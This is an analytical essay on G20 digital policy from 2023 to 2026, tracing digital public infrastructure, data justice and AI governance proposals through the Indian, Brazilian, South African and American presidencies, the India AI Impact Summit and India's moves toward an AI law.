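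They called their approach "data justice", meaning that the public interest should determine how institutions use data. An identity system that works for 99 per cent of users is a success by most engineering standards, but a data justice advocate would want to know who the other 1 per cent are and whether they were already poor or marginalised. The members therefore wanted citizens to help design DPI and digital services to complement offline ones rather than simply replace them. They also favoured "distributive and communal ownership of information and technology", a phrase that would not have fitted in the Indian statement.

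The Policy Innovation Lab's *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), which compares four presidencies, finds a similar contrast between the two host countries, in which India supplied the "what" and "how" of DPI and Brazil supplied the "why" and the safeguards. This is fair but slightly oversimplified, because the Indian task force had also asked for data protection law and checks on power.

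Sarma put his name to both statements, but this does not prove he changed his mind, since the hosts and most of the members were different. The article he wrote alone in December 2023, between the two statements, is much closer in outlook to the Indian one. But he did agree to lead a group that openly blamed digitalisation for exclusion, which his article had not done.

### What survived in Brazil and South Africa

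G20 digital ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, in September 2024 and in Cape Town a year later. A third meeting on technology followed in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026.

| Idea | Maceió, 2024 | Cape Town, 2025 | Chapel Hill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPI | Recalled India's framework and added principles on digital identity | Recalled India's repository and added voluntary guides | Absent |
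| Data for development | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Absent |
| Data20 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Mandatory assessments and audits of high-risk AI | Absent | Absent, but support for developing audit tools | Absent |
| Public computing resources | Support for helping developing countries to use computing power | Support for cooperation on computing facilities | Computing power as a condition for AI in public services |

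The G20's (2024) Maceió declaration shares much of the task force's vocabulary. The ministers worried that AI could widen the gap between countries, and they committed to risk-based, people-centred policies. They wanted AI that moderates or generates online content to be "auditable", but they did not require audits. The Policy Innovation Lab misleadingly lists mandatory audits and rights assessments among the features of Brazil's agenda without making clear that the ministers had agreed to neither. The ministers only took note of the engagement groups' work, including Think20's.

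The principles on digital identity were the most useful result for people at risk of exclusion. Brazil developed them with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the ministers welcomed them. According to the Policy Innovation Lab, they include keeping non-digital alternatives so that nobody loses an essential service because they lack a digital identity. A woman with worn fingerprints, for example, needs this protection, but the principles do not oblige governments to provide it.

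South Africa kept DPI as one of four digital priorities. Its presidency produced a set of governance guidelines and a voluntary method for estimating the social value of DPI investments. The Cape Town statement also mentioned a financing initiative for DPI in developing countries "as articulated during the Indian Presidency", which must mean the One Future Alliance. It suggested that governments could create data pools for small firms and AI start-ups. But South Africa issued all this only as a chair's statement.

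In November 2025, G20 leaders welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative, the closest they came to the public computing resources the task force had proposed. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 leaders adopted declaration in South Africa summit* describes the initiative as a voluntary platform between the G20 and the African Union to promote access to computing power, skilled people and representative datasets. It depends on voluntary contributions.

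Data20 did not appear in any of the ministers' texts, and governments had little interest in creating another body. The South African Presidency (2025) reported that members "strongly support streamlining", because the G20 already had more than 20 working groups and several task forces. Members often named the digital economy as a subject worth keeping, so their reluctance was about adding groups more than about the subject.

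### The American presidency

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025, ending the run of developing-country hosts that the white paper had relied on. The Daily Dispatch's *US eyes back-to-basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency next year* (2025) had reported a plan to keep only the leaders' summit and the financial track. The cuts were smaller than that. Asianet Newsable's *US hosts G20 Sherpa meet sans South Africa, signals new G20 era* describes four working groups and three themes, one of which was new technologies such as AI. The United States also excluded South Africa, so the previous host was not there to pass on its work.

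The US Department of State promised prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens" in *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025). According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026), a White House official said before the Chapel Hill meeting that the US would ask members not to build new institutions for governing AI. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. A Data20 or a global accountability framework would have been the kind of institution Washington opposed.

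The G20's (2026) statement from Chapel Hill largely follows the American position. Ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while still allowing international discussions. They acknowledged the G20's AI principles and wanted governments to test AI in public services and measure the results. They did not mention the Digital Economy Working Group.

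They also agreed on the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these, governments should apply each sector's existing rules and write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot handle. They should also consider what people lose when regulation delays a useful technology. A government could still require audits of high-risk AI if it found a gap in its laws, but the G20 would not encourage it to do so.

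The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) calls the outcome a "historic moment of unity". The statement was issued only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so it is not evidence of South Africa's consent. It still has more formal support than the Cape Town statement. The leaders have yet to decide how much of the Chapel Hill statement to adopt. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA: The Miami Summit* (2026) dates their meeting to 14 and 15 December 2026.

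## From digital infrastructure to AI rules, 2025 to 2026

### GeoTechnoGraphy

Sarma's longest account of who holds power over technology is *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025), a book he wrote with Samir Saran. The title stands for "a coalition between geography, technology, and society", as quoted in CEBRI's *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, a review in a Brazilian foreign policy journal. Saran and Sarma argue that place still matters in the internet age. People now form "cloud societies", online communities that cross borders, but the members still live in particular countries and often campaign about local grievances. One example, in an extract from the book called *The New Power Map*, is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Trump had roughly 40 million followers across three platforms, but Saran and Sarma think he won the election because he understood the mood in neglected towns.

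A few large companies own most of the channels on which these communities depend. Saran and Sarma (2025), in *2 experts on the 'design flaws' in today's era*, trace the resulting conflicts to four faults:

- platforms carry American ideas of free speech into countries that draw the limits elsewhere;
- private companies provide services that citizens rely on, but ignore local law;
- the United States leads in innovation and Europe in regulation, so principles that pass for "universal" come from a few rich places;
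- poorer countries adopt technologies before they have institutions to supervise them, as when Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months in 2021.

The two authors want basic rules for technology companies, but they reject "big gov" and prefer "light-touch regulations". They present India's DPI as a public counterweight to the companies.

They are too quick to assume that a government speaks for its citizens. One of their examples of corporate impunity is WhatsApp's threat in 2024 to leave India if the government kept requiring it to break end-to-end encryption. They conclude that such companies undermine "governments and citizens", but encryption also protects citizens from their government. CEBRI's reviewer had a different reservation, that states funded and encouraged the big technology companies, so a contest between states and companies is partly a contest among states. This matters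 more for AI, where a government can use its own companies' products as leverage over other countries.

### Twenty-two events and seven recommendations

Sarma's main text on AI is *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma 2026), a report published shortly before the February 2026 summit. It summarises 22 events that ORF and its partners had held since August 2025. His co-authors, Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes, work for ORF Middle East. Sarma is the most senior of the three but is listed last, so he may not have done most of the drafting.

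Eight of the events were in India, four elsewhere in Asia or in Egypt, three in South Africa, four in Europe and three in the United States. None was in Latin America, Southeast Asia or any of India's neighbours. Indian ministries or missions were partners in four events, and the Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of ORF's largest donor, was a partner in two. The authors list the topics of each event but not the speakers or their disagreements. Any "consensus" they report is among people whom ORF and its partners had invited.

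It is easy to credit the authors with ideas that they only reported. The table separates the two.

| Subject | What participants proposed | What the authors recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and languages | A Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund (Cairo) | No fund |
| International oversight | An AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board (Johannesburg) | Adaptive governance, with no new body |
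| Partnerships | A Middle Eastern and North African alliance to combine energy, talent, data and industry (Cairo) | Coalitions of "tech middle powers" and other Global South countries |
| Data | Joint trials linking Indian and EU health data systems (Barcelona) | Local data protection laws that set the consent needed for training AI |
| Skills | Training that combines AI with expertise in another field (Barcelona) | The same, with more investment in teachers |
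| Energy | Treating AI infrastructure as critical national infrastructure (Abu Dhabi) | Planning computing together with energy and water |

Their two remaining recommendations were for India to lead in uses of AI and for other countries to build AI on DPI.

The Financial Stability Board monitors risks to the world's financial system and coordinates the national authorities that regulate it. It cannot compel them, but its members review one another's compliance. An AI forum of this kind could have asked governments to show what they knew about the systems built or used in their countries. The participants in Johannesburg left open who would join and what companies would have to disclose.

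Sarma had earlier backed proposals for a Data20, an innovation fund and a global accountability framework for AI, none of which governments had adopted. The 2026 recommendations are easier for governments to accept because they involve no new institution or stated sum of money, but they are also less useful to a minister who wants to know what to set up. The change may reflect experience, or simply the report's purpose of condensing other people's discussions.

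### Data from digital public infrastructure

Speakers at ORF's Dubai event in January 2026 made the most detailed case for combining AI with DPI. They argued that each layer of DPI produces structured, high-quality data for a known purpose, which is what AI developers need. Payment fraud shows how this could work. Every UPI transfer leaves a record of the amount, the time and the accounts involved. Customers report some transfers as fraudulent, and the banks mark those records. A developer can train a model on the marked and unmarked records to recognise patterns that tend to accompany fraud, and a bank can then use the model to stop a suspicious transfer before the money leaves.

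AI can improve DPI in return. According to ORF Middle East, the Dubai speakers cited voice systems that help people who struggle with the on-screen language. They also thought that open networks would stop a few intermediaries from controlling the data. Yadav and colleagues accepted most of this and recommended India's model as a foundation for AI in other countries, where small firms could build on the same public systems as large ones.

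DPI mostly records transactions. A payment record may show that a farmer paid a seed merchant, but not how well the crop grew. Such records are enough to detect fraud or assess a loan, but much of the AI that ORF's participants wanted would need speech in smaller languages, medical images with expert labels, or material from village schools. Participants at the women's health roundtable in New Delhi asked for new annotated health datasets, which suggests that India's digital systems were not already producing them.

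The records also leave some people out. The Dubai speakers mentioned nomadic and undocumented groups, who may barely appear in them. A model trained only on records of people the system already serves may work badly for everyone else, and a developer who tests it on the same records won't notice.

Consent is harder still when a lender trains a model on the bank records it receives through an account aggregator. Even after a customer's permission expires, her records still influence the model. Removing that influence is difficult, and deleting her file does not do it. Yadav and colleagues asked for clear legal terms on consent for training, which is an improvement on Sarma's 2023 article about DPI, but they did not explain whether a customer could refuse and still get the loan.

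Even researchers in India have had trouble using the data. In June 2026 the National Council of Applied Economic Research (NCAER), a think tank in New Delhi, held a workshop on AI and DPI to find research programmes that would help "unlock" data from Aadhaar, UPI, the goods and services tax, road tolls and telecoms (NCAER, 2026). A country that copied India's systems would still need rules on who could use the data and for what.

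A defender of DPI could reply that people will produce data anyway, and that without public systems much of it will belong to foreign platforms, which may use it on terms no local regulator has approved. A government can at least apply its rules to public systems. This is a good reason to build DPI with AI in mind, but the benefits will probably be largest in finance, tax and welfare, and much smaller in health or education unless someone pays to collect better data.

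India's success with digital public infrastructure (DPI) is weaker evidence that it can govern AI. A government authority runs Aadhaar, chooses its technical rules and can change them. Most of the leading AI models belong to foreign companies, and officials cannot list in advance every answer a model might give. A government that runs an identity system learns how to coordinate ministries, agree on standards and serve a huge population. These skills will help India introduce AI into public services, but they will not enable it to determine whether a model is safe.

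### Leading in uses of AI

Yadav and colleagues recommended that India aim to be the world's "use-case capital" instead of competing in "a frontier model race it need not win". Frontier models are the most capable general models, which only a few companies can afford to build. India's advantage would be its size and variety. A crop advice tool that works in many Indian languages, on cheap phones with poor connections, has a fair chance of working in Kenya. India would test such tools at home, exchange experience with other developing countries and export the tools that succeed.

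The slogan came from the electronics ministry's top official, who had said in January that India could be the global capital of AI use cases. The authors cited a news report of the remark. The idea has some practical support. *AI Governance In South Asia*, by CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes more than thirty uses on trial through India's national AI mission. It also describes tuberculosis screening in Sri Lanka and a landslide warning system in Nepal, so India is not the only country in the region with tools to share. ORF has kept to this position. In December 2026 its vice president Rudra Chaudhuri called India a coming global model for large-scale adoption, according to Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026).

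Critics of this strategy worry about dependence. In *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty*, Waghre (2025) described how disputes with Washington over tariffs and Russian oil intensified India's debate about technological sovereignty. On 12 June 2026, according to the American legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An Indian hospital that had built its patient enquiry service on one of them, for example, would have had to suspend the service for nearly three weeks or switch to a model that nobody had tested on its patients.

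Soon afterwards, Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, cited the American restrictions and observed that India "consumes AI" but does not drive innovation in the underlying models. In October, Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, urged the country to develop its own capabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026). Sarvam would benefit from such a policy, but the risk he warned of could still be real.

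Sarma had acknowledged much of this. In the book, he and Saran wrote that countries want recognition as producers, "not merely as markets for technologies developed elsewhere". The 2026 report also warns that the United States controls the upper end of the AI supply chain and could limit what other countries develop. It proposes coalitions between middle powers, which would take years to produce a substitute for a leading model.

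The strategy can still work despite this objection if India prepares a fallback. To keep a hospital service running, India needs only an adequate model that runs on machines in the country and that no foreign government can switch off. Each important service also needs to have practised changing over to its fallback. Open models, which anyone can download and run, could fill this role, and participants at ORF's Doha event favoured investment in smaller language models. But participants at the Menlo Park event noted a widening performance gap between open and proprietary models, so the fallback might be noticeably worse. The report was right that India need not win the race, but it should have included a plan for losing access to the winner's products.

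They also hoped that India would become "a living AI laboratory", but did not discuss what this would mean for the patients, pupils and welfare claimants, many of them poor, on whom the tools would be tested. If India is to take on the risk of finding out which tools work, it needs a way to compensate people when the tools fail them.

### The summit and the place of safety

The summit took place in New Delhi later that month. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, written for an institute in Singapore, counted delegations from over 80 countries, about 20 heads of state and about 300,000 participants. Attendance was far higher than at the previous summit in Paris, which had about 1,000 representatives, but the number of countries may not have been higher. Yadav and colleagues put the number of states in Paris at more than 100 and had expected more in New Delhi.

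They had also expected ORF's events to contribute to the leaders' declaration. A resemblance between the two texts would be poor evidence that the events did so, because ORF had chosen event themes that matched the summit's priorities.

Institutions sympathetic to India's aims gave favourable early assessments of the summit. Rai thought it had affirmed India's resolve to help lead the AI revolution. In *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, written for ORF's American affiliate, Bean judged that India was "riding high" and urged Washington to make cooperation a priority. Bean added that the summit's goals would need co-investment.

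The summit's design gives some support to the objection that safety received too little attention. Safety was the main subject when Britain began the series in 2023. In New Delhi, "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, and most of the others concerned development or access. Yadav and colleagues wrote that safety would "retain" its importance, but only one of their seven recommendations is mainly about making AI systems safe.

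ORF's own events had covered more topics. In New Delhi, panellists discussed early-warning systems for technologies with both civilian and military uses. In Geneva, the topics included agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the failures that could spread when someone abandons such a system while it is still connected to others. The recommendations mention resilience in general terms but do not include testing powerful models before release, reporting serious incidents or restricting dangerous capabilities.

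India had reasons for its emphasis. Delaying a useful medical tool could harm people who are already in danger because they cannot reach a doctor, and developing countries had had little influence over the earlier agenda. But these countries are also exposed to cyberattacks and unreliable models, often with fewer specialists to deal with them. A summit for the Global South could have treated safety as one of its members' interests, which would have made its recommendations stronger.

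### Voluntary guidelines and a dedicated law

The recommendation that does address safety is for "adaptive, context-sensitive" governance. Participants had told ORF that no universal standard of AI safety exists, so the authors wanted regulators to test each use in its own setting. For example, regulators could check that a chatbot for farmers gives accurate advice in the local language, and that a system for flagging welfare fraud does not accuse honest people. They could run both tests in sandboxes, which are supervised trials with limited numbers of users. At Barcelona and Johannesburg, participants warned against copying another country's rules wholesale and asked for requirements that small firms could afford to meet.

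India's government had taken a similar course in its voluntary AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, which rest on seven principles that officials call "sutras". According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the guidelines put "innovation over restraint" and recommend an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute. CeRAI found that none of the five South Asian countries it studied had a separate AI law, so India's approach was normal for the region.

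The guidelines had critics before and after the summit. In January, Aneja wrote in *Aligning AI with the Public Interest* (2026) that competition between countries and pressure from companies had weakened the impulse to regulate, and that India's techno-legal approach also fell short. In April, The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* (2026) called for regulation and accountability alongside promotion, with a new institutional framework. Jain and Tiwari went further, asking for comprehensive legislation to protect workers and require approval before companies automate work in healthcare or finance.

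Whether rules should be binding is a separate question from whether they should cover each use or the underlying model. Careless companies can ignore a voluntary guideline, though it may help careful ones. Jain and Tiwari's proposal for healthcare and finance also applies to particular uses, so a government could accept the report's advice on flexibility and still pass a strict law.

Regulating only the uses of AI has a more serious weakness. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school all build services on the same general model, and the model sometimes presents false information as fact. Three regulators would each have to discover the fault, and none of them might have the power to make the developer fix it. Dealing with such faults requires a regulator for the model as well as checks on each service. Yadav and colleagues did not rule this out, but their recommendation places no duty on developers.

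Targeted rules can still work well when the harm is clear. In February 2026 the government amended its internet rules to define AI-generated content and make platforms remove it within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. Routine editing and good-faith educational work are exempt. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) describes a proposal for labels that stay visible throughout a video. The amendments are binding and specific, but three hours gives a platform little time to contest a bad order.

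The government then began moving towards a broader law. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that a newly formed official body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing in April to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. In July S. Krishnan, the top official at the electronics ministry, said that existing law had been adequate so far but that "probably the time has come" for separate legislation.

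On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that it would focus on safety and deepfakes. Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw also wanted a "techno-legal solution", a term Sarma's task force had favoured in 2023. Although software can check whether a video carries a label, it cannot check whether a model's medical advice is sound. By 23 October Vaishnaw thought the risks warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

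Sarma does not appear to have taken a public position in his own name on either the guidelines or a dedicated law. The nearest evidence is the book's support for light regulation and the report's support for adaptive rules, but he wrote both with others, and both came out before the government changed course. It is unclear from either whether he would now support binding duties for companies that build general models.

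The consultation paper had still not appeared in early December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The article also noted worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before it was published, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that tests of unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An Indian regulator who examined only particular uses of AI in India would have had no occasion to test those models.
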